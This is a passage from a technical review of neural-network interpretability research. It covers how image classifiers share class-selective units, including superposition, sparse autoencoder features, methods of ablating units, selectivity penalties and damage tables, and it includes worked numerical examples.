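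A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has five units and represents ten features, each by switching on a different pair. Cauliflowers switch on u1 and u2, while clocks switch on u1 and u3. Unit u1 is then in both class sets, but the next layer can still detect cauliflowers by computing

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1)$$

The cauliflower detector equals 1 for a cauliflower and 0 for a clock. It fails if a picture contains a clock and a lamp that switches on u2 and u4, because u1 and u2 are then both active and the detector fires by mistake. Superposition is therefore practical only when few features appear at once, and it works best when features that share units rarely appear together.

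In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied this interference in small networks trained to output the absolute values of six numbers. Twelve hidden units, two per number, are enough to do this exactly, and in the twelve-unit network each input contributed only to its own output. In networks with ten, eight and six hidden units, inputs also made positive and negative contributions to outputs that should not depend on them. These contributions largely cancelled out, and the networks still performed well. A score that counted only the positive contributions would show that unrelated inputs shared units, but not the cancellation that limits their effect on each other's outputs.

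If a network reuses units roughly at random, unrelated classes should overlap about as much as expected by chance. Superposition can therefore explain why cauliflowers and clocks share a channel, but it doesn't by itself explain why similar classes share more units than dissimilar ones.

### Complete overlap with perfect separation

In the earlier example, cats and dogs shared both units although their activations didn't overlap. The next layer can tell such classes apart. Suppose class A produces activations of (3, 1) on two units, class B produces (1, 3), and all other classes produce (0, 0). Both units belong to both class sets, so the Jaccard index is 1. But the next layer can separate A from B with a weight of 1 on the first unit and −1 on the second, because $u_1-u_2$ is 2 for A and −2 for B.

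Reading the units together can also remove variation that affects both of them. If a brighter photograph adds 2 to both activations, class B produces (3, 5). The first unit then has the same activation as it does for an ordinary image of A, but the difference between the two units is still −2.

The Jaccard index of 1 also depends on counting $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the things that classes share. The same activations can be described with two combinations of the units:

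$$p=\frac{3u_1-u_2}{8},\qquad q=\frac{3u_2-u_1}{8}$$

Class A now produces (1, 0) and class B produces (0, 1). If $p$ and $q$ are the elements, the two classes share nothing and the Jaccard index is 0. The change loses no information, because the original values can be recovered from $u_1=3p+q$ and $u_2=p+3q$. Conversely, a network with a separate unit for each class would appear to share everything if a researcher measured suitable mixtures of its units.

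Units can be polysemantic even without superposition, because the features a network uses may not line up with single units. This example has two units and two classes, so it is not superposition.

Single units are still a good place to start because ReLU and similar functions act on each unit separately. This distinguishes a unit from an arbitrary mixture of units and somewhat favors aligning features with units during training. The argument applies to convolutional channels after ReLU and to the MLP neurons of a vision transformer. It applies much less to the running total to which a transformer's heads and MLPs add their outputs, because no such function acts on its individual entries. However, the next layer takes weighted sums of units, so it can use $p$ as easily as $u_1$.

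### Are other directions easier to interpret?

A weighted combination of units corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so it is called a direction. Klindt and colleagues compared single channels with directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They clustered images by their activations and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They then used an automated measure of visual similarity to score each channel and direction by how alike its five most activating images were. The 256 directions scored higher on average than the 256 channels, and also did better than directions from several other methods.

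But the comparison favours the directions, because each one comes from a set of images with similar activations, so its top images are likely to resemble each other. The researchers also found a gap between directions and channels in untrained networks. The directions' advantage was largest when the researchers judged similarity by colour and smaller when they used class labels, so it is weak evidence about how classes share units in later layers.

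Most recent work looks for directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of learned directions. Researchers call these directions features. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The vector $z$ usually has several times as many entries as the layer has units, which may allow features in superposition to separate into different entries.

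In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured whether the classes that activate a feature form a natural group. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns without class labels. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet group that contains all the classes it responds to, then calculated what share of that group's ImageNet classes activate it. A feature that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else scores 1.

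| Directions tested | Number | Number scoring above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 |

In one late layer, 90 features each exactly matched a group of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. These features are good evidence that related classes can share a meaningful direction even when no original unit matches the group.

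Only about 0.12% of all features scored above 0.75, and a feature that responds to one class scores 1 by definition. The comparison with original units also partly measures sparsity. A unit that is positive for half of all classes, spread across WordNet, scores only about 0.5, even if its strongest responses are all to whales. A fairer baseline would use features that respond to equally few classes, such as those of an SAE trained on an untrained network.

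Other studies also find that SAE features are related to classes. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) compared CIFAR-100 classes through the SAE features of a CLIP model and found that the pairs with the highest cosine similarity were classes that could plausibly be confused. *SALVE* (2025) reports strongly class-specific features in an 18-layer residual network and a vision transformer. Its example classes, church and English springer spaniel, have little in common, so one would expect them to share few features.

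The overlap between classes can also depend on the type of sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared four types on DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes. Features commonly fired together in three of the types, but in the fourth only certain pairs of features did.

The link between a feature and its classes may not be stable either. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) assigned classes to each feature of six ordinary kinds of SAE, first on training images and then on validation images. The mean cosine similarity between the two assignments ranged from 0.09 to 0.56 across the six. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the 29% to 62% of features that never fired on the validation images. If those features scored zero, the remaining 67% in the SAE with the highest mean averaged about 0.83, which is fairly stable. In the SAE with the lowest mean,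 the remaining features averaged only about 0.24 on the same assumption.

Their own method, ClasSAE, learns the class assignments during training, and its mean similarities were 0.82 to 0.85. It assigns an average of 40 classes to each feature, but the group fixed that average in advance, so it doesn't measure how much sharing the network contains.

SAEs can also hide sharing through feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one fires. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that absorption systematically weakened the hierarchies of SAEs trained on visual data. If a "corgi" feature suppresses the "dog" feature on corgi images and a "terrier" feature does the same on terrier images, corgis and terriers appear to share no dog feature. In partial absorption, the general feature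 weakens as the specific one strengthens, and could fall below a cut-off.

Features that never fire can inflate overlap, just as silent units do. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) compared tasks instead of image classes and found an average Jaccard index of 0.906, but only 50 of the 4,096 features ever fired. Two random sets that each held 47 or 48 of those 50 would overlap about as much, and the paper warns that its sets may be saturated.

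### Separate top units, common processing

A low overlap between two classes does not show that the network processes them separately. Class sets usually contain only the most active or most selective units in a layer, but the next layer also receives input from the rest.

Many weak differences can add up to a strong one. Suppose the best single unit separates cats from dogs by two standard deviations. Another 200 units differ between the classes by only 0.2 standard deviations each, so none of them enters either class set. If their variation is independent, adding them together, with the signs arranged so that the differences point the same way, separates the classes by

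$$0.2\times\sqrt{200}\approx 2.8$$

standard deviations, which is more than the best unit achieves. Variation in real units is often correlated, which usually makes the gain smaller. Still, researchers can sometimes decode a class from units that prefer other classes, so leaving a unit out of a class set doesn't mean that it carries no information about the class.

A unit can matter to a class even if it is silent on images of that class. Hamblin's group points out that a banana detector is useful only if it doesn't respond to ducks' bills. Suppose a yellow, curved shape excites the detector, and a unit that responds to feathers has a negative weight to the detector. The feather unit cancels the excitation when the picture shows a duck. It is silent on bananas, so it is never included in the banana set. Multiplying activation by gradient doesn't reveal its role either, because its activation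 on bananas is zero. Without it, though, the network might label ducks as bananas.

The group found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1, an older convolutional network. In some images, one curve excited a known curve detector, but another curve elsewhere in the image inhibited it through negative weights and kept it from firing. Class sets based only on what excites a unit leave out this inhibition.

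Two classes can also have separate units in one layer but depend on the same units in the layer before. For example, a cat unit and a dog unit may both get much of their input from the same fur detector. The class sets in the later layer would then not overlap, although ablating the fur detector could affect both classes. Comparing the inputs to the two units, as Hesse's group did for two classes that shared one channel, would show the common source.

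## Whether class-selective units matter to the network

A unit can respond strongly to one class and still have little effect on how the network classifies images of that class. Ablation tests for this effect directly. The first ablation studies of class-selective units, from 2018, reached conclusions that seemed to contradict each other. Their networks are old and their figures are mostly of historical interest, but the causes of the disagreement still affect ablation studies.

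### How to ablate a unit

Ablating one unit takes four steps:

1. Run the intact network on a set of test images and record its answers.
2. Choose a unit and a replacement for its output.
3. Run the same images again, overwriting the unit's output with the replacement and letting the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

For a convolutional channel, the replacement covers every position in the feature map. The weights of the other units stay the same, so the network can't adapt to the ablation.

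Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set a unit's weights and constant term to zero instead of overwriting its output. This usually has the same effect as setting the output to zero, but the result can differ in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Zeroing only the weights before this step leaves the unit with a constant output, which may not be zero.

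The replacement value matters more. Zero works well for a unit that is silent on most images, because later layers often receive zero from it anyway. But u1 in the eight-unit network averages 8 or 9 for every class, so the later layers never learned to work without its constant contribution. Setting it to zero could ruin the network's accuracy even though u1 hardly distinguishes between classes.

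Mean ablation replaces a unit's output with its mean, which removes only the variation around that mean. But a selective unit may never produce its mean value. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for cats and 0 for the other nine classes, so its mean is 1. Mean ablation removes nine tenths of the signal from cat images and adds a weak cat signal to every truck image. If the network then classifies some trucks as cats, it may look as though recognizing trucks depended on the cat unit.

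Morcos and colleagues compared zero ablation with mean ablation on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mean ablation did significantly more damage, so they used zero ablation in their other experiments. But *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found that mean ablation did slightly less damage than zero ablation in a few fully connected networks.

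A third option is to copy the unit's output from another image. The unit really does produce this value, but the result depends on which image supplies it. If the original image shows a cat, copying the value from another cat image leaves the cat signal in place, while copying it from a truck image removes the signal. Copying a cat image's value into a truck image adds false evidence of a cat and can create a combination of activations that no real photograph would produce. Averaging over many source images makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

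### What to measure afterwards

Overall accuracy is the simplest measure, but it hardly changes when a network with hundreds of classes can no longer recognize one of them, as in the ski resort example. Gains on other classes can hide even that small change.

Per-class accuracy avoids this problem but is noisier, especially if the researcher reports only the class with the largest drop. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 4% of images, half of them for the better, and these changes are equally likely in every class. With 200 test images for each of 365 classes, we would expect the worst-hit class to lose about 4 percentage points by chance. With 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, it would lose about 9.

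Accuracy also changes only when the correct class gains or loses first place, so a fall to second and a fall to fortieth count as the same error. The rank of the correct class distinguishes them, but it depends on how many similar classes there are. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a small drop in one breed's score could lower it several places, while the same drop might not change the rank of a class that is unlike the others.

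For their ImageNet network, Morcos's group used top-5 accuracy, a coarse measure of rank that counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five choices. To compare selectivity with importance, they used the test loss, which is based on the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss rises when that probability falls, even if the predicted label stays the same, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

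### A poor guide to overall performance

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues asked whether a unit's selectivity index predicts how much the network depends on that unit. They tested a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They set units to zero one at a time and compared each unit's index with the effect on the loss.

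They measured the relationship between selectivity and importance with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation was 0.095 for the MNIST network, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

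Morcos and Barrett told a general audience that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons whose responses are hard to interpret. Their paper also suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, partly because batch normalisation improves networks and makes their units less selective. This is weak evidence of harm, since batch normalisation also changes many other things about training.

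The experiment measured each unit's importance to the network as a whole. A unit that the network needs only to recognize cats would count as unimportant, because cats are one class among ten or a thousand.

### Losses that the average hides

Zhou's group repeated the test and measured accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on scenes only slightly, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

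For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one kind of scene by over 10 points. But removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, as the earlier study would suggest.

The worst-affected of 365 classes will lose some accuracy by chance, so the group needed a baseline. They replaced the units with the same number of random directions, each a weighted combination of units, and removed those one at a time. Chance inflates the worst-class loss equally in both cases, but removing real units still produced larger losses. Information about particular classes is therefore concentrated in single units to some extent, rather than spread evenly over all directions.

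The group also found that ablating more selective units did less harm to overall accuracy but more harm to the worst-hit class. They called selectivity a good predictor of the harm to that class. Barrett and colleagues, whose 2018 review shares two authors with the original study, put the correlation between selectivity and the change in the worst-hit class's accuracy at about −0.22 and called it relatively weak. The sign is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

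Both groups were therefore right about what they measured. They still disagree about how well selectivity predicts damage to a single class. A value of −0.22 is too weak to justify treating a unit as important just because its selectivity index is high.

Selectivity scores also only partly predict which class a unit's removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from the scores of units in three copies of AlexNet, then tested it on two other copies. It was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The prediction is hard because the class hurt most is not always the obvious one. Removing the bed unit hurt youth hostels more than bedrooms, perhaps because bedrooms contain more clues besides the bed.

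Training methods affect these results. When the group applied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, to the last convolutional layer, the worst-class losses fell greatly there but rose in the layer before it. Single units may therefore matter to single classes in one version of a network but not in another with similar accuracy.

### Duplicates and differences between layers

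Removing one unit at a time can miss a unit's importance when another unit does the same job. Suppose two identical units each add 2 to the "cat" output, and "cat" leads "dog" by 3. Removing either unit leaves "cat" ahead by 1, so the label stays the same and both units look unimportant. Removing both puts "dog" ahead by 1 and changes the label.

Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation. They ranked the neurons by a score and removed more and more of them from one end of the ranking, recording the accuracy along the way. Their networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons for MNIST and small pictures of clothing, and four hidden layers of 250 or 500 neurons for CIFAR-10. They averaged each result over 50 networks, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

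Their selectivity score treats a neuron's output $T$ as either on or off. For each class $y$, it compares how often the neuron is on for that class with how often it is on overall, and it keeps the largest difference:

$$\max_y \sum_{t\in\{\text{on},\,\text{off}\}} P(t\mid y)\,\log\frac{P(t\mid y)}{P(t)}$$

With ten equally common classes, a neuron gets the highest possible score, $\log 10$, if it is on for one class and off for the rest, or off for one class and on for the rest. Martin's silent unit would therefore get the highest score here, although its selectivity index was only 0.07. This study uses "selectivity" in a somewhat different sense from the study it was checking.

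The group first ranked all the neurons in a network together. Like Morcos's group, they found that high scores did not identify the most important neurons. Neurons with little information about class were especially important, and removing them first severely damaged networks trained with dropout. But most of these neurons were in the first layer, where they detected general features that the whole second layer depended on, so removing them destroyed the input to every later layer.

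The researchers then ranked the neurons within each layer separately, and in networks with ReLU the relationship reversed. Removing the most informative or selective neurons in a layer generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the least informative did less. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Scores rise with depth while the damage from ablation falls, so ranking neurons across all layers mostly reflects differences between layers rather than between neurons in the same layer.

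In this study, cumulative removal made selectivity look beneficial only when neurons were compared within the same layer. Cumulative removal across the whole network still agreed with the original claim. Later papers often leave out the within-layer comparison and attribute the result to cumulative removal alone.

Duplication was nevertheless extensive. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the group had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, before the network could no longer classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance, so removing any one of them would have had almost no visible effect.

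A neuron can also matter to the network without being selective. The group describes two neurons that are each on half the time for both of two classes. An input belongs to one class if exactly one of the neurons is on, and to the other if both or neither are. Neither neuron is selective, but removing either one reduces accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing. A class set chosen by selectivity would leave out both.

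The positive relationship within layers was weak in networks that used batch normalisation or had the sigmoid as their non-linear function. The convolutional networks in the original study used batch normalisation, which may explain why they showed no positive relationship even when each layer was examined separately.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests what happens when a network loses a unit it was trained with. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), removing single units can't show whether selectivity is beneficial. A network might come to depend on a unit selective for cats even though, trained differently, it would have worked just as well without one.

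To test this, Leavitt and Morcos changed what the network was trained to do. A classifier normally learns by reducing a loss that is high when it gives the correct class a low probability. They added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability, and $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

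The table shows the effect of the penalty on three convolutional networks. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and data | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No detectable change |
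| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | About 1 point lower |

A unit with a selectivity index of 0.22 still responds about 1.6 times as strongly to its best class as to the others. ResNet18 became more accurate when its units' class preferences were weakened to this level, and its accuracy fell below the original level only when mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

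Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested lowered it significantly, and the largest reduced it to about 25%. Most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had clearly fallen, which is evidence against units having become selective by going inactive for nearly all inputs.

The two-point gain is harder to interpret than the lack of harm, because the training procedure calculated selectivity separately for each small batch of images. A batch of 256 would contain only one or two images from each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, so the penalty might also have discouraged strong responses to individual photographs. That could reduce overfitting even if class selectivity wasn't the problem. Either explanation for the gain is consistent with the finding that networks can do well with much less selectivity.

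### Checking for hidden selectivity

A network could satisfy the penalty and keep its selective signals by spreading each one over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted combination of them is. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

They first compared networks with canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of units in one network that vary together with combinations in another. Mixing a network's signals among its units doesn't change the result if the mixing is linear and reversible. If the penalty had only mixed the signals, networks trained with it should have differed from ordinary networks about as much as from one another. They differed more from ordinary networks at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18. The penalty had therefore changed more than the mixing, though this alone doesn't show that the lost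 signals were the selective ones.

In a second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum was always higher than the selectivity of the individual units, as expected, but it fell as the penalty grew stronger, so selectivity had decreased in combinations of units as well as in single units.

The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective combinations were about as selective as before. This is probably unavoidable, because the output layer recognises each class by taking a weighted sum of the units before it. Some combination near the end of the network therefore has to distinguish the class. Single units can be much less selective, as in the earlier example where two units were both active for classes A and B but a combination of them responded only to A.

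### Selectivity early in training

It is puzzling that networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in a 50-layer residual network through all 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three of the network's four modules (groups of layers) but stayed high in the last.

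The group then removed channels cumulatively from each module, either at random or starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, removing selective channels did more damage early in training than later, while the damage from random removal hardly changed. At every stage of training, random removal still did more damage than removing selective channels in the first three modules, but less in the last.

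To test whether the early rise in selectivity mattered, the group applied the selectivity penalty to the first three modules with $\alpha=-20$, far stronger than the most effective setting for ResNet18. Applying it from the start of training significantly lowered final accuracy, but introducing it after one to five epochs made little difference. The group concludes that selective units are important in the first epoch and afterward are mostly remnants of early training.

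They suggest this happens because the network behaves almost linearly at first, so later layers can use simple class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut. In support, they found that early and late layers represented images similarly at the start of training and diverged soon afterwards. They present the explanation as speculation, and the similarity doesn't show that the later layers used the selective signals.

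A very strong penalty in the first epoch might also disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Applying an equally strong penalty to some other property of the activations would help to test this. When the group switched off the selectivity penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs.

The strength of the penalty accounts for most of the difference between these results and the finding that a penalty can be harmless or even helpful from the start. At $\alpha=-1$, the setting that worked best for ResNet18, Ranadive and colleagues also saw little harm. Leavitt and Morcos, who kept the penalty on throughout training, found that stronger penalties eventually lowered accuracy. Together the two studies suggest that a network can work well with less selectivity from the beginning, but that suppressing nearly all of it in the first epoch is harmful.

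### Repairing units instead of removing them

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) tests, outside classification, whether the units that respond most to something are the right ones to change. It uses radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. The main network is a vision transformer that sees about a quarter of the patches in an image and reconstructs the rest. Speckle makes its reconstructions worse.

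They found 38 MLP neurons that responded selectively to speckle, 36 of which stayed selective when most of the image was hidden. They then tried to repair the network by giving chosen neurons the activations they would have had on a clean copy of the same image. With $r$ for the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene, the repair recovers this share of the loss:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{r_{\text{repaired}}-r_{\text{noisy}}}{r_{\text{clean}}-r_{\text{noisy}}}$$

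Repairing the 36 selective neurons gave a recovery of −2.5%, meaning the reconstructions became slightly worse. Repairing 64 other neurons in the first layer gave 44.1%. The pair chose those 64 by multiplying each neuron's change in activation by its gradient, which gives a score similar to the attribution scores described earlier. They measured the recovery on new scenes.

In a further experiment, the 64 neurons were repaired while the 36 speckle-selective ones were held at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. The repair therefore hardly depended on the speckle-selective neurons returning to normal. Those neurons may still affect the network's output, because holding a neuron at its noisy value doesn't remove its contribution.

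The headline comparison is somewhat biased against the selective neurons. There were fewer of them, they were spread over all twelve layers, and the other 64 neurons were chosen by a method designed to find neurons that affect the reconstruction score. In a follow-up that excluded the first layer and used equal numbers of neurons, selection by attribution still recovered 18.8%, compared with −3.1% for selection by response to speckle.

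The study also shows that the same 64 neurons could look like the best place to intervene or a harmful one, depending on what replaced their output. When they received clean activations from a different scene, recovery was −20.2%, even though the changes were as large as those from the correct scene. With their average clean activations, recovery was −34.4%.

The importance of the 64 neurons also depended on the task. When Singh and Krishna used the network's activations to classify land cover, speckle lowered the average precision from 47.75 to 28.22. Repairing the whole first MLP raised it by 4.28 points, but repairing only the 64 neurons had no detectable effect. These neurons were selective for noise or useful for reconstruction, so the study is not direct evidence about class-selective units. But it is another example of a unit's response being a poor guide to the effect of changing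 it.

### Where the findings still conflict

Some of these claims are compatible because one trained network can rely on a unit that another network, trained on the same task, might not need. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a bed unit can ruin a trained network's recognition of youth hostels. Leavitt and Morcos showed that networks trained to have units that are less selective can classify just as well, so another network might learn to recognise youth hostels without a bed unit.

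The conflict between Amjad's group and Ranadive's group is harder to explain. Both removed units cumulatively from limited parts of a network and measured overall accuracy. Amjad's group found that removing the most selective neurons in a layer generally did more damage than removing random ones, while Ranadive's group found that it did less damage in three of the four modules. Duplication can't easily explain the difference, because both groups removed many units at once. Comparing units across layers could explain a small part of it, since each module contains several layers.

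The networks differed in ways that could matter more. One study used small fully connected networks, and its positive relationship weakened with batch normalisation. The other used a deep residual network, which normally includes batch normalisation. The two selectivity scores also treat units that are inactive for one class very differently. Ranking the units of the same networks by both scores, one layer at a time and with and without batch normalisation, would show which of these differences explains the studies' different results. Recording accuracy for each class would also show whether the selective units in the early modules matter to a few classes, which can't be determined from either study's overall figures.

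## Removing whole sets of class units

A network may still recognize a class after losing any one unit, but fail to recognize it after losing the class's whole set. Removing whole sets also tests whether removing one class's set harms other classes whose sets overlap with it. A damage table lists the effect of each removal on every class.

### Building a damage table

Write $P_b$ for the intact network's accuracy on class $b$, and $P_b^{-a}$ for its accuracy on $b$ after the removal of class $a$'s set. The relative loss is

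$$D(a,b)=\frac{P_b-P_b^{-a}}{P_b}$$

Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of cats, 90% of dogs and 90% of trucks. The table shows the accuracy that remains after each removal, with the relative loss in brackets. For example, removing the cat set leaves 30% accuracy on cats, so the relative loss is (90 − 30)/90, or 66.7%.

| Set removed | Cat | Dog | Truck | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
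| Cat | 30% (66.7%) | 60% (33.3%) | 88% (2.2%) | 48.9 |
| Dog | 70% (22.2%) | 35% (61.1%) | 89% (1.1%) | 49.4 |
| Truck | 86% (4.4%) | 88% (2.2%) | 40% (55.6%) | 52.2 |

The specificity score in the last column is the loss on the set's own class minus the mean loss on the other classes:

$$S(a)=D(a,a)-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{b\neq a}D(a,b)$$

The truck set does the least damage to its own class but has the highest specificity, because it hardly affects cats and dogs. Specificity uses the mean loss on other classes, which can hide a large loss on one of them. The cat set's mean loss on other classes is 17.8%, which is not close to the loss on either dogs or trucks. With 100 classes, a similar class that loses 60% of its accuracy lowers the score by only 0.6 points, so it helps to report the largest loss on another class as well.

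The table isn't symmetric. Removing the cat set reduces accuracy on dogs by 33.3% relative to its original value, while removing the dog set reduces accuracy on cats by 22.2%. The network may use more of the cat units to recognize dogs than dog units to recognize cats, but the cat set may also be larger, or dog classification may be easier to disrupt. The difference could also be noise. The two drops differ by 10 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points with 100 test images per class and about 2 points with 1,000.

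The network's wrong answers are also worth recording, because the same drop in accuracy can have different causes. If the shared units detect fur, removing them lowers the cat and dog outputs together, so the network should mislabel dogs as trucks more often than as cats. If removing the cat set makes the network label dogs as cats, some of the removed units were probably suppressing the cat output.

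### Choosing sets to compare with

Removing any large group of units does some harm, so each entry needs a baseline. The simplest one comes from random sets $R_1,\dots,R_m$ with the same number of units in each layer as the class set:

$$E(a,b)=D(a,b)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D(R_i,b)$$

If removing random sets of units as large as the cat set reduces dog accuracy by 10% on average, only 23.3 points of the 33.3% drop from removing the cat set are specific to that set.

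Each class needs its own baseline because some classes lose more accuracy than others when random units are removed. Meyes and colleagues removed a random half of a layer's units, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. In their network for handwritten digits, sevens lost the most accuracy and threes the least. In the networks for Japanese characters and clothing, classes that were harder to recognise before the removal tended to lose more, with rank correlations of 0.6 and 0.48. Neither correlation was statistically significant with only ten classes.

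The average damage over random sets can be misleading when a few units matter to every class. A random set that includes a unit like u1 from the eight-unit network may ruin accuracy on every class, while most random sets do little damage. The fraction of random sets that do at least as much damage as the class set is easier to interpret.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used this comparison on image classifiers. They grouped units that were strongly connected or had correlated activity, then compared each group with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. The groups were among the most damaging sets to remove more often than chance would predict, although they weren't always more damaging on average. Units in a group also responded to common features more consistently than random units did, except when the feature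 was the class label, so a group can matter to a network without being specific to any class.

With 19 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, which is too large for testing every entry in a full damage table. A table for ten classes has 100 entries, so a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less for each entry. Reaching that threshold takes at least 1,999 random sets.

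Random sets also tend to be less active than class sets, and setting a weakly active unit to zero changes little. Removing a class set could therefore do more damage simply because its units are more active. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, shows one way to choose fairer controls. For each learned feature tied to a physical concept, the method picks the ten features without that tie that are closest to it in mean activation and output strength, then applies the same intervention to all of them.

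Matching control units by their activity on cat images is stricter than matching by their activity on all images, because the control then removes as much activity from cat images as the cat set does. In the eight-unit network, u5 responds only to cats and u6 only to dogs, and both average 1.33 over all images, so u6 would match u5 on that average. But u6 is already zero on cat images, so setting it to zero can't affect them, and removing u5 would automatically have the larger effect.

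Another check is to group the units by activity and examine each group separately. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) did this with language model features that respond to a single token (a word or part of a word). Removing them did more damage than removing equally active controls, even in the least active quarter, so high activity alone did not explain the damage.

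### Removing shared and private units separately

The damage table shows that removing the cat set harms dog classification, but not whether the units it shares with the dog set are responsible. Suppose each set has 60 units and they have 20 in common. The researcher can remove three groups in turn: the 20 shared units, the 40 only in the cat set and the 40 only in the dog set.

The table gives two possible outcomes for the invented network. Both are consistent with the damage table above.

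| Units removed | Outcome 1: cat | Outcome 1: dog | Outcome 2: cat | Outcome 2: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 shared | 72% | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| 40 only in the cat set | 48% | 86% | 38% | 64% |
| 40 only in the dog set | 87% | 62% | 74% | 42% |

In outcome 1, the shared units account for nearly all the damage that each set does to the other class. In outcome 2, removing the shared units does little damage, and most of the damage to dogs comes from units found only in the cat set. Some of those units may have just missed the cut-off for the dog set. Others may help to recognise dogs by staying silent or by inhibiting another output, which activity-based scores don't detect. Overlap would explain the damage poorly in outcome 2, even though the Jaccard index is 0.2 in both outcomes.

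The shared group is half the size of each of the other two, so removing it would tend to cause a smaller loss. Removing random samples of 20 units from each of the larger groups makes the comparison fairer. The losses from removing the groups separately may not add up to the loss from removing the whole set, because units can duplicate each other or work only in combination.

Removing a group of units shared by cats and dogs can also cause little accuracy loss because it lowers the cat and dog outputs together. The network would then make new errors on cat and dog images only where the truck output was already nearly as high as the correct one. In a network trained on many animals and few vehicles, a small loss might therefore be weak evidence of how much the animal classes share.

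### Selective units and active units

Meyes's group looked for sets of units that act together, without first choosing units for each class. They recorded each unit's response at every position to 9,984 test images. They then used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, to map the units so that those with similar responses were near each other. They coloured each unit on the map by its activity, its selectivity or the effect of removing it.

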